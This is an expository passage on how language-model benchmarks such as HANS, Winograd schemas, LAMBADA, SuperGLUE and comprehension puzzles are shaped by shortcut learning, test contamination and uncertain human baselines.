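The training data encouraged the models to learn such rules. They trained on MNLI, a popular collection of sentence pairs, in which 2,158 pairs fit the first rule and only 261 contradict it. A model that always applied the rule to these pairs would be right 89% of the time. Half of the exceptions were also easy to account for, because the first sentence had a negation such as "not" and the second didn't.

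McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new sentence pairs, called HANS. The rules give the right answer for only half of them. All four models they tested had scored well on MNLI, including BERT, a transformer from Google that was among the best of its time. On HANS, the models were almost always right when the rules were right, but when the rules were wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Random guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

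BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, despite its errors on HANS. McCoy and colleagues point out that it did well on other tests that require this, and that adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced these errors. BERT seems not to have used this ability on HANS because its training rarely required it.

The ordinary test score doesn't show whether a model relies on shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding them, retested BERT and got 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on pairs where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Training that counteracts the shortcuts raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. The MNLI score fell only slightly, to 83.7%.

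Larger models have done better on HANS, but unevenly. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several models without first showing them any examples. The table shows the models' accuracy on sentence pairs where each rule gives the wrong answer.

| Model | Word overlap | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
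| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |

The models chose among three answers, two of which mean that the second sentence doesn't follow, so random guessing would score about 67% here. GPT-4 had largely stopped using the overlap rule, but it had other weaknesses. Its score fell from 85.6% on ordinary pairs to 54.3% when the researchers added an irrelevant truth, such as "and green is not red", to the second sentence.

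Examples in the prompt can help or hurt. After Yuan and colleagues showed LLaMA2-70B three examples from MNLI, it got less than 4% of the pairs right when any of the rules gave the wrong answer, and nearly 100% when the rules gave the right one. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with them. The models differ, but a likely reason for the different results is that Madaan and colleagues took examples from each test's own data. HANS examples show a model that the overlap rule fails, while a few MNLI examples tend to support it. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

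The comparison with LAMBADA is limited because BERT learned the overlap rule from hundreds of thousands of pairs made in the same way as its test, whereas GPT-2 had no such training for LAMBADA and GPT-3 had only a handful of examples in its prompt. Neither GPT model had much chance to learn quirks of this test, but they could still have learned patterns that work in fiction generally, such as predicting a name that has come up recently.

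### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that was supposed to make such habits useless. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators.

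Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema. The tester picks one sentence of each pair at random and asks what the pronoun refers to. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so it is right only half the time. A model that always picked the most recent noun would score about 50%, while people score about 95%. LAMBADA lacks this protection because each passage has only one version.

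The test seemed much too hard for any existing system. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the best entry in a 2016 competition got 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. Language models with some further training on such problems reached 72.5% on the schemas themselves in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped create the test, still conclude that solving the schemas does not by itself show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that he expected clever engineers to find brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever".

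Some schemas were flawed. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees, so word association gives the answer. Trichelair and colleagues found 37 sentences like this among the 273 in the standard set. But a model that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these flaws explain little of the 90% score.

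Elazar and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the rest of the progress might come from lenient scoring, subtler flaws in the sentences, and knowledge leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues also report that models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the correct explanation for that choice.

This history supports a narrower conclusion than Hofstadter's, that success on the schemas didn't show whether the models of 2019 had common sense. To argue that the models lacked it, Kocijan and colleagues relied on other evidence, such as nonsensical answers from the language models of the time, and that evidence is now out of date.

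Later models still scored high, but some had been trained on the test sentences. GPT-3 got 88.6% on the schemas, and its developers found 132 of them in its training data, although in a different format. It scored 90.2% on the sentences that overlapped with its training data and 86.2% on those that didn't, a difference that chance could easily produce with so few sentences. WinoGrande, a much larger successor to the schemas, has less of this overlap. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites estimates that only about 1% of the sentences in its public validation set appear online, but adds that nobody knows how much this affects scores.

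### Why it matters that the novels are online

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes two ways a test can end up in text collected from the web. The test's creators may have built it from web pages, or someone may have uploaded the finished test. Both apply to LAMBADA, since the novels it was drawn from and the test passages are online.

Whether a model was trained on the source texts matters more for LAMBADA than for most tests. If a test asks questions about Wikipedia articles, a model may have been trained on an article without seeing the questions. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) makes this point about several popular tests, where a close match with the training text doesn't necessarily reveal the answer. In LAMBADA, however, the answer is the next word of the novel, so any complete copy of the novel contains it.

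A model that has trained on a sentence once won't necessarily have memorised it. Models train on hundreds of billions of words or more, and they memorise text more reliably when they are large and the text occurs many times. To find out whether memorisation raises a score, researchers have to identify which test passages were in a model's training data and compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the rest.

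### The overlap figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3

The usual method is to look for short sequences of words that occur in both the test and the training data. A 75-word passage contains 68 overlapping sequences of eight words, or 63 of 13 words. Searching for shorter sequences finds more real copies, but also more ordinary phrases that happen to occur in both.

Radford and colleagues checked whether LAMBADA passages overlapped with GPT-2's training data by comparing eight-word sequences, ignoring capitals and punctuation. On average, 1.2% of the sequences in a passage also appeared in the training data, and only about one passage in 200 had a significant overlap. GPT-2 did better on those passages, but there were too few of them to affect its overall score much.

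GPT-3's developers marked a LAMBADA passage as suspect if any 13-word sequence in it also appeared in the training data. This flagged 2,209 of the 5,153 test passages, or 43%. The developers had tried to remove test material before training, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They examined the matches and concluded that much of the contamination in LAMBADA was genuine, not just a result of common phrases.

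| Model and format | Accuracy on all passages | Accuracy without overlapping passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.2% | 62.9% |
| GPT-3, fill-in-the-blank with examples | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-3, without blanks | 77.8% | 77.2% |

Removing the overlapping passages lowers the scores by 0.3 to 0.6 points. In the fill-in-the-blank format, GPT-3 got 86.9% of the overlapping passages right and 86.0% of the others, a difference of about one standard error.

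The effect is so small partly because most of GPT-3's training text wasn't repeated very often during training. Training covered one of the two book collections about twice and less than half of the other. The developers also searched web pages that they had collected but never used in training, so some of the flagged passages may not have been in the training text.

The comparison could still miss an effect of memory if the unflagged passages happened to be easier. The developers acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, because small models, which memorise much less, would then have shown a different pattern, and they didn't. Even where the filter worked, it removed the matching words and some surrounding text but usually kept the rest of the document. GPT-3 could therefore have been trained on other parts of the same novel that feature the passage's characters, and an overlap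 check wouldn't detect this.

The amount of overlap varies with the training data. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, used much the same method and flagged 1,125 LAMBADA passages, or 22%. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied GPT-3's 13-word check to 12 other tests and found matches for less than 0.3% of the items in nine of them. In the other three, the matches were in the background passages and didn't reveal the answers.

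### Checks without the training data

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders need other ways to check whether a model has memorised a test. One method uses the order of the items in the test file. A model that has memorised the file should assign a higher probability to the items in their published order than in a shuffled one, while a model that has never seen it should show no systematic difference.

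*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) applied this method to LAMBADA and found no significant sign of memorisation in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B or Pythia-1.4B. To check the method's sensitivity, the researchers also added test files to a model's training data. The method reliably detected files that occurred at least ten times, but not files that occurred only once. It also can't show whether a model was trained on the novels, because the passages don't appear there in the same order as in the test file.

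Another approach is to compare models trained on different texts. *Gaperon* (2025), which trained French and English models, left out a collection called Books for copyright reasons and found early in training that its model was well behind others on LAMBADA. The paper suspects that training on Books might artificially boost rival models' scores. But the collection it links to appears to consist of public-domain books, whereas the LAMBADA passages come from recent self-published novels. The rivals may instead have learned more about how fiction works, which would be a legitimate advantage.

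The Gaperon developers also deliberately trained some models on test questions, to see how much this contamination could raise their scores. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, their largest model rose from 52% to 80%. The models still got some questions wrong, and the more heavily contaminated ones went over the test material several hundred times, which the developers think is unlikely to happen by accident.

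### Three experiments on newer models

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, March 2026) reported three contamination experiments on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3. It called these frontier models, although some were nearly two years old by then. The experiments used MMLU, not LAMBADA, but the methods could apply to either.

In the first experiment, they searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences as well as the correct answer. This was true of 13.8% of the questions. To estimate how much contamination had raised accuracy, they multiplied the reported accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and then by 0.4, which gave about four points. Madaan and colleagues had measured this effect directly on HANS and other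 inference tests by rescoring two models without the overlapping items, and found virtually no inflation.

In the second experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions. In one version, it described people or things indirectly instead of naming them, and the average accuracy of the six models fell 7.0 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. A model that relied on remembered wording would lose accuracy in this way. So would a student if the new wording were harder to follow or changed the meaning, but nobody gave the reworded questions to people. GPT-4o's accuracy did not fall, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost 14.6 points. The paper does not explain why its breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

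In the third experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar hid either one word of a question or one of its wrong answers, and asked the models to restore the missing text. On average, the models restored enough to count as contaminated on 72.5% of the questions. The researchers compared this with random guessing, which would almost never produce the right word.

That comparison is wrong because a good language model should be able to restore many hidden words in questions it has never seen. People can often do the same with unfamiliar texts in a cloze test. Wrong answer options can be predictable too, for example when the visible options are 10, 20 and 40 metres. A fair test would also hide words in newly written questions of the same kind and count only the difference between the two scores as evidence of memory. Without that test, the 72.5% could reflect memory, skill at prediction or both.

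DeepSeek-R1's results are also odd. It got only 29.2% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and never restored a hidden word exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute this to a special kind of memorisation. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, so a simpler explanation is that their software misread its answers.

The experiments show that many MMLU questions are easy to find online and that some models are sensitive to wording, but they don't establish how much of any score comes from memory.

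### How much of the LAMBADA score each explanation covers

The available evidence suggests that memory explains very little of the rise in scores. Most of the rise came with GPT-3, which scored 86.4% overall and 86.0% on passages with no detectable overlap with its training data. PaLM later added 3.3 points, reaching 89.7%. Even if that whole gain came from memorised novels, memory would account for less than four of PaLM's points, not counting any help GPT-3 got from other chapters of the same books. Memory is harder to rule out for more recent models, which have more parameters and usually more training text. It could easily account for a gain of a few points over PaLM.

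Shallow cues could explain much more. Cues that require almost no understanding cover about a quarter of the passages. The best reading model of 2017 got about half of all the passages right by combining such cues with guessing and perhaps some real understanding. A similar combination could account for slightly more than half of PaLM's score.

That leaves at least 41% of passages that PaLM must have solved and the reader got wrong. Some of these may be among the 17% where the right word was not available to the reader. But in at least 24% of passages, the right word was available to the reader and only PaLM chose it. Picking the most frequent word or the only available name won't explain many of these. The format accounts for some of the gain, since GPT-3 scored about ten points higher with a fill-in-the-blank format and examples than with plain text.

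The rest must come from better prediction, which could mean following the story or using many subtler patterns. LAMBADA can't distinguish between these, because both usually lead to the same word in its passages. HANS could expose the overlap rule only because half of its sentence pairs were written to make the rule fail.

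## What "human-level" means and how people actually score

A model has reached human level on LAMBADA if it scores at least as well as people do on the same test. There are three figures for this human baseline, and they lead to different conclusions about whether GPT-3 and PaLM have reached it.

| Human score | Where it comes from | GPT-3 (86.4%) | PaLM (89.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | The two readers who had to guess each word before its passage could enter the dataset | Behind | Behind |
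| "95%+" | OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 | Behind | Behind |
| 86% | One person who tried 100 passages in 2017 | Level | Slightly ahead |

### Three baselines for LAMBADA

Paperno and colleagues kept only passages that both readers got right, so the 100% human score follows from how they selected the passages and doesn't show that other readers would do as well.

OpenAI listed human accuracy as "95%+" in a table next to GPT-2's 63.24%, along with a human perplexity of "~1–2", and gave no source for either human figure. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, suspect that the accuracy figure was an educated guess based on how LAMBADA was built. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 1.92, within the human range, but its accuracy was almost nine points below 95%.

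The same table lists human accuracy on the Children's Book Test as 96% for common nouns and 92% for names, again without a source. Hill and colleagues had measured 81.6% for both. GPT-2 scored 93.3% on common nouns and 89.05% on names, slightly below the table's human figures but well above those Hill and colleagues measured.

Of the three LAMBADA figures, only the 86% comes from giving the finished test to someone new. Chu and colleagues had an annotator try 100 passages, and they describe the result as an estimate of how often a third reader would agree with the first two.

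The 95% confidence interval for 86 correct answers out of 100 runs from about 78% to 91%, which includes both GPT-3's score and PaLM's. Reducing the margin of error to 3.7 points, the gap between this reader and PaLM, would take about 340 passages. The interval accounts for chance in which passages were sampled, but not for differences between readers, because only one reader was tested.

The result counts against OpenAI's figure, at least for this reader. Someone who gets 95% of such passages right would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of missing 14 or more out of 100. Other people might do better, but nobody has shown that they do.

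### How selection raises people's scores

People do well on LAMBADA largely because the dataset contains only passages that people got right. Without that selection, their scores are far lower. In the first human step of the selection, readers failed on 84–86% of the passages. Chu and colleagues' annotator got 36 of 100 passages from the unfiltered control set right.

The selection of passages also widened the gap between the annotator and the best language model of 2016, an LSTM. The annotator led by 14 points on the control set's ordinary passages, where the LSTM scored 21.9%, and by 86 points on LAMBADA.

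Even having the answer in the passage helps much less on unfiltered text. When the passage contained the answer, the annotator got 79 of 87 words right in LAMBADA but only six of 12 in the control set. The best neural network of 2017 got 65.6% right on control passages that contained the answer, compared with the annotator's 50%. But 12 passages are too few to show that the network was better, and it had fewer words to choose from than the annotator because it could answer only with words from the passage.

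The human steps in the filtering can also explain why a third reader misses some passages. First readers' guesses were right about 15% of the time. Second readers, who saw only the passages that survived, were right about 57% of the time, and the annotator, who read third, scored 86%. The score rises each time because a correct guess makes it more likely, but not certain, that the passage is easy.

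As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 candidate passages. For 100 of them, 90% of readers can guess the last word, but for the other 900, only 7% can.

| | Easy passages | Hard passages | Share guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 900 | – |
| After the first reader | 90 | 63 | 15% |
| After the second reader | 81 | 4 | 56% |
| Guessed by a third reader | 73 | 0 | 86% |

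These figures match the real percentages quite well, although the example ignores the step where people saw only the last sentence, and other assumptions would fit too. If the example is roughly right, about 5% of LAMBADA's passages were included because two readers made lucky guesses. A typical reader would miss nearly all of those and a tenth of the rest, even after reading carefully and understanding the story.

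A score much above 95% would also be hard to interpret. A model that scored 98% would have to get many of the lucky passages right, perhaps because it had memorised the novels or was better than readers at predicting novelists' word choices. A test's noise ceiling is the score above which it can't separate better models from worse ones, because its own answers are uncertain. Nobody knows exactly where LAMBADA's ceiling is.

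In an online discussion of GPT-3, one participant took its imperfect LAMBADA score as clear evidence that it was worse than people at predicting text. Another objected that the comparison was unfair because the examples had been selected for being easy for humans. The second participant still found LAMBADA more interesting than ordinary text prediction, because the score depends little on details such as whether a writer prefers "that's" or "that is".

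The objection seems right, but its effect depends on the result. If people beat a model on passages chosen to suit people, that is weak evidence that they predict text better in general. But if a model matches a new reader on those passages, it has done so despite a disadvantage. GPT-3's score of 86.4% is therefore quite good evidence that it could predict these particular words about as often as a person could, although it had examples in its prompt and the human score came from only one person.

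### People against models on ordinary text

Shlegeris and colleagues tested people and models on random extracts from OpenWebText, a collection of text from web pages, so the text was not chosen to favor either side. They built a website where players guessed the next token, saw the right one, and then guessed the one after it. The 60 players were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total.

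The players were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo, a model with only 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, and they still scored between 26% and 32%.

One objection is that the models might have trained on the test text. Shlegeris and colleagues checked this on another large collection, where they knew which text the models had trained on. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters got 54.5% of tokens right on the training text and 54.7% on text held back from training, so memorization probably had little effect.

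The other objection is that people don't think in tokens. A player who correctly expects "unhappiness" also has to know that the model's vocabulary splits it after "un". The website rejected guesses that weren't valid tokens, and the researchers excluded the 6.3% of cases that players couldn't type. They also repeated the comparison using only whole-word tokens, about 62% of the total, and the gap narrowed considerably. They don't know how much of the narrowing came from removing awkward tokens, because the restriction also removed many rare names, which a model is more likely to know than a person.

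An earlier study got a similar result with whole words. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) had 50 people predict the words of a podcast. Together they were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

### Measuring a person's perplexity

Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to measure people's perplexity. This is much harder than measuring a model's, because nobody can write down a probability for each of the about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

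An earlier estimate avoided the problem by using people's ratings of sentences instead of their predictions. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12 per word, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. The 12 came from a 2017 study in which people rated sentences on how human they sounded. The researchers fitted a curve relating these ratings to the perplexity of the models that had written the sentences, then extended it far beyond the best of those models to the rating of human writing. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the figure, mainly because of this extrapolation.

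They asked people about two tokens at a time instead. A player saw up to 120 tokens of text, followed by two candidates, the real next token and one from the smallest GPT-2 model. The player then rated how likely the first candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 values between 1% and 99%.

Such comparisons are enough in principle, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, and y is the real next token, then

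h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x), where r(x) = h(x) / h(y)

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and a person thought the two others were a half and a quarter as likely as the real one. The sum would be 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the person must have given the real token a probability of 1/1.75, or about 0.57.

With 50,000 tokens, nobody could answer a question about each. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a small sample of n tokens that GPT-2 generated:

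Σ r(x) ≈ (1/n) × the total of r(x) / g(x) over the sampled tokens

Here g(x) is the probability GPT-2 gave to x. GPT-2 proposes probable tokens more often, so dividing by g(x) gives each answer about them less weight.

Players could have cheated by learning to recognise GPT-2's suggestions. The researchers discouraged this through the scoring. If x was the real token, a player who had given it probability p earned g(x) × log(p), and if y was the real one, the player earned g(y) × log(1 − p). The chance of the first case, from the player's point of view, is proportional to h(x) × g(y), and the chance of the second to h(y) × g(x). The expected reward is therefore proportional to

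g(x) × g(y) × [h(x) × log(p) + h(y) × log(1 − p)]

GPT-2's probabilities multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect which p is best. The best p is always h(x) / (h(x) + h(y)), the ratio the researchers wanted.

Of the 54 participants, 19 finished a set of 40 rounds and 11 finished a set of 80, for a total of 1,640 comparisons. People's estimated perplexity was higher than that of GPT-2 models with as few as 117 million parameters.

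This calculation is much less reliable than the accuracy result. It covers only 120 extracts, and it assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind and chooses the best answer under a scoring rule that some players said was hard to understand. Players could answer at most 99%, which counts the other token as 1/99 as likely as the real one. If GPT-2 had given that other token a probability of one in 10,000, the answer would add 10,000/99, or about 101, to the total. In a sample of ten, that alone would push the person's estimated probability for the real token below 0.1, no matter how sure they were.

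Shlegeris and colleagues dealt with part of this by rounding the models' answers to the same 11 values. They also note that small samples tend to have the opposite effect, making perplexity look too low, by up to half a bit in their checks. The difference between people and models was much larger than that. Still, they accept that the human perplexity is probably high partly because people are bad at stating probabilities. The experiment shows that people do worse than models at this game, but it gives only a rough idea of how well people predict text.

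One critic also argued that the contest was unfair because the people had to read a screen and use a mouse, so a proper comparison would require the model to do the same, perhaps through a robot. The reply was that if a system does a task better through any interface that people can use in practice, it will replace them at that task whether or not the contest was fair. That is a good answer if the question is about jobs, but the interface matters when comparing linguistic ability, and the whole-word results suggest that it accounted for some of the gap.

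### How models could win in general and lose on LAMBADA

The smallest GPT-2 model predicted web text about as well as people, or better. On LAMBADA it scored 46% even with the stop-word filter, 40 points below Chu and colleagues' annotator. These results are compatible because the two tests contain very different tokens.

Predicting most tokens in ordinary text depends on knowing things like spelling, common phrases, formatting and the names of minor public figures, which gives a great advantage to a model trained on millions of web pages. Only a few tokens depend mainly on following what has happened, and LAMBADA consists of passages chosen to test those. Suppose that 95% of tokens are ordinary, and a model gets 58% of them right while a person gets 27%. On the other 5%, the model gets 10% and the person gets 80%. Overall, the model would score 56% and the person 30%, close to the real scores,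 even though the model got most of the tokens that require following a story wrong.

Shlegeris and colleagues give another reason why people can write better than GPT-2 but predict worse. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to know all the likely ones and their probabilities. Much of what helps with prediction, such as knowing a website's punctuation habits, doesn't affect whether the text makes sense.

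This weakens any simple argument from prediction scores to understanding. If predicting ordinary text better meant understanding it better, a model with 125 million parameters would understand web pages better than the staff of an AI laboratory, which hardly anyone believes. Defenders of the argument can reply that only the few words that require following the text matter, but then an average over all words is the wrong measure for comparing models with people.

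The human baseline also affects forecasts that use human performance at prediction as a target. One online estimate, which relied partly on OpenAI's unsourced figure for human performance on LAMBADA, concluded that a model would need about 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing power to predict text as well as people. In Shlegeris and colleagues' experiments, much smaller models than GPT-3 already predicted text better than people.

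### "Superhuman" scores on SuperGLUE

Other language tests also have uncertain human baselines. In July 2019 a model scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the human estimate of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced GLUE with a harder collection of tasks. The researchers tested each candidate task on people and on a BERT-based model, then dropped those that were too hard for people without much training or too easy for the model. So people's lead on SuperGLUE came partly from selection, as it did on LAMBADA, although the SuperGLUE researchers selected whole tasks instead of single items.

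On RTE, an inference test, people were nearly eight points ahead of machines in 2019, and Wang and colleagues expected the gap to be hard to close. By 2023 the best systems had passed people on RTE and on five of the other nine tasks (two of the nine are diagnostic sets).

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers obtained the human scores. The table shows six of the ten tasks, with the highest score among the five leading systems on each.

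| Task | Best system | People | Basis of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 92.4 | 89.0 | Majority vote of five people on 100 items |
| MultiRC: questions that draw on several sentences | 89.6 | 81.8 | Majority vote of four people on 166 items |
| ReCoRD: a name missing from a statement about a news story | 96.4 | 91.7 | Online workers at $3.60 an hour |
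| RTE: whether one sentence follows from another | 96.0 | 93.6 | Majority vote of five people on 500 items |
| COPA: choosing the likelier cause or effect | 99.4 | 100.0 | Majority vote of five people on 100 items |
| WiC: whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 77.7 | 80.0 | Average of individual scores on 300 items |

For most of these tasks, people answered only a sample of the questions the systems answered. For BoolQ, the sample was 3% of the test. The 95% confidence interval for 89 right out of 100 is about 81% to 94%, which includes the best system's 92.4%, so that score doesn't establish that the system was better than people.

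Human scores also differ in whether they measure individuals or a group's majority vote. A majority vote among five people is usually more accurate than any one of them. If each were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the vote would be right 94% of the time. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so the real gain would be smaller. Still, a vote would probably have raised the human score on WiC, where researchers averaged individuals' scores, and put the systems further behind.

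Declerck and colleagues suggest that pay of $3.60 an hour could also be one reason for the large gap on ReCoRD. On MultiRC, where the pay is unknown, people got 18.2% wrong even though they only had to choose between true and false. IBM matched its computers against champions at chess and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but a language model that beats the human baseline may only have beaten a few underpaid people working quickly.

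Some of the official answers are wrong or doubtful. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the listed answer is "true". A careful reader who answers "false" loses a point, but a system trained on thousands of similar items may still give the listed answer by using a shortcut.

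The top-scoring systems had trained on these tasks. ChatGPT, tested without examples, did worse than people on all five tasks for which Declerck and colleagues give its scores. On COPA it scored 58.0, where guessing gives 50. Yet ChatGPT was far more useful to most people than the specialised systems with "superhuman" scores. Brown and colleagues had warned in 2020 that scores may overstate what specially trained models can do, even when a score is "nominally at human-level". These results are old, and current models would do much better on COPA, but the results show that one system could score higher than another on these tests without having more general skill with language.

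### Human-level and human-equivalent

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023) collects a series of forecasts, begun in 2020, of how fast language models would improve on certain benchmarks as they grew. In the discussion of the first forecast, a language researcher objected that reaching human-level performance on a benchmark like SuperGLUE is a much weaker achievement than being equivalent to a human.

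The objection relies on the noise ceiling. People who label test items have little context and no real purpose in mind, so they interpret difficult items differently and disagree. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 800 of them clear and 200 that people could reasonably answer either way. The official answers to those 200 are more or less arbitrary. A perfect reader would get all 800 clear questions right and about half of the others, and so score about 90%. A system that could handle only the clear questions and guessed on the rest would also score about 90%.

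The two would be very different outside the test. The perfect reader would know which questions were ambiguous, what each interpretation depended on, and what further information would settle it. A human-equivalent system would have to be sensitive to all of that, but the benchmark treats it as noise. On this view, a model matching people on SuperGLUE mainly shows that people's answers there aren't very reliable, and an employer who cared about the result wouldn't accept 18% wrong answers from a person either.

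Equal scores can also hide different mistakes on unambiguous questions. If a person and a model each get 90% of 1,000 questions right, they may miss the same 100 questions, or they may share no mistakes and give different answers to 200 questions. Only in the first case would it be reasonable to expect the model to do what the person does on new material.

A defender of the forecasts accepted much of this but doubted that it mattered in practice. The defender argued that people and models are built so differently that each will be better at some things for no deep reason. By the time models are better at everything, they will be vastly better at most things, so the more useful question is when they pass people on most tasks. In chess, computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but for a long time a person and a computer together could beat a computer alone, so people must still have been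 better in some positions. Requiring computers to be better in every position would have dated their victory at least 20 years too late.

The right standard depends on the purpose. An average score is a reasonable guide to whether a model is worth using for a task, as long as the test resembles the task and someone checks for serious errors. It is a poor guide to whether a model understands language as a person does, because that depends on how the model would handle the cases that the average leaves out. But equivalence is too strict a standard if it requires a model to share people's weaknesses, since a model that never misread a sentence would fail it without understanding any less than a person.

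Researchers could get much closer to an answer on LAMBADA without a new dataset by having 20 people each read the same 500 test passages and recording which ones each person missed. That would give a proper human baseline, an estimate of the noise ceiling, and a list of passages that nearly everyone gets right. A model that understood stories as people do should miss very few passages on that list. If a model matched the human score but mostly missed passages on that list, while correctly guessing words that hardly any reader could, it would be reading very differently from people.

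## Whether models' comprehension holds under controlled and repeated questions

Someone who understands a sentence can answer a question about it however the question is worded, and will give the same answer when asked again. LAMBADA can't test this because it has only one version of each passage. A more direct test is to repeat or slightly change a question and see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't. People also make mistakes, so a model's errors are hard to interpret until people have answered the same questions.

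### Forty puzzles about who did what to whom

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 short English puzzles for *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, using common verbs and no pronouns or negation. One puzzle is whether Mary deceived Lucy, given that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary". The answer is yes.

They measured two things. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the expected yes or no. Stability is the share of questions that get the same answer all three times. A stable answer can still be wrong, and a certain amount of stability comes from chance alone. If a model has probability p of being right on each try, and the tries are independent, then

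stability = p³ + (1 − p)³

A model that guesses at random is stable on 25% of the questions, and one with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly is stable on 73%. A higher figure means the errors fall mostly on particular questions.

The researchers tested seven models in December 2023 and February 2024. GPT-4 did best, with 83% of its answers correct. Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%, and the other four, including Google's Bard and Gemini, did no better than chance. The 400 people who took the test got about 90% right. The models' stability ranged from 66% for Bard to 83% for Falcon. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models "lack a real understanding of language". They also noted that 51 people got everything right and GPT-4 didn't, but this compares GPT-4 with the best eighth of the people, selected after the results were known.

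Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) reply directly in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, arguing that the puzzles are harder and stranger than they look. In one puzzle, Steve hugged Molly and Molly kissed Donna, and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly. The expected answer is no, but strictly the text leaves this open, and people often return a kiss. Verbs like "kiss", "hug" and "greet" appear in 40% of the questions, and both people and the weakest models made more mistakes on those questions.

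Rakshit and colleagues also had new judges mark the models' 840 longer answers. At least 80% of the judges disagreed with the original mark on 245 answers. They accepted 191 of these, which the original study had marked wrong. Correcting all 245 marks would raise the models' average on the longer answers by about 16 points.

Rakshit and colleagues gave the puzzles to 120 new people. Those who could see the text while answering got 85% right, and those who could no longer see it got 73%. They prefer the 73% figure because people normally take in language once, in order. But the models could look back at the text, so 85% seems the fairer comparison. Either way, two newer models, o1-mini and GPT-5, outscored people by getting every question right. The puzzles are online, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training.

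### The same puzzles in twelve languages

Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, had linguists translate the puzzles into 11 more languages. In each language, 40 native speakers answered every question three times with one word. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 each did the same in 40 separate runs. When the study appeared in February 2026, these models were between 12 and 21 months old, and GPT-5 had been out for six months.

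The table gives average accuracy, as estimated by the study's statistical model.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Russian | 97% | 81% | 91% | 90% |
| German | 94% | 87% | 82% | 88% |
| Catalan | 94% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| Dutch | 95% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Turkish | 96% | 78% | 85% | 88% |
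| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
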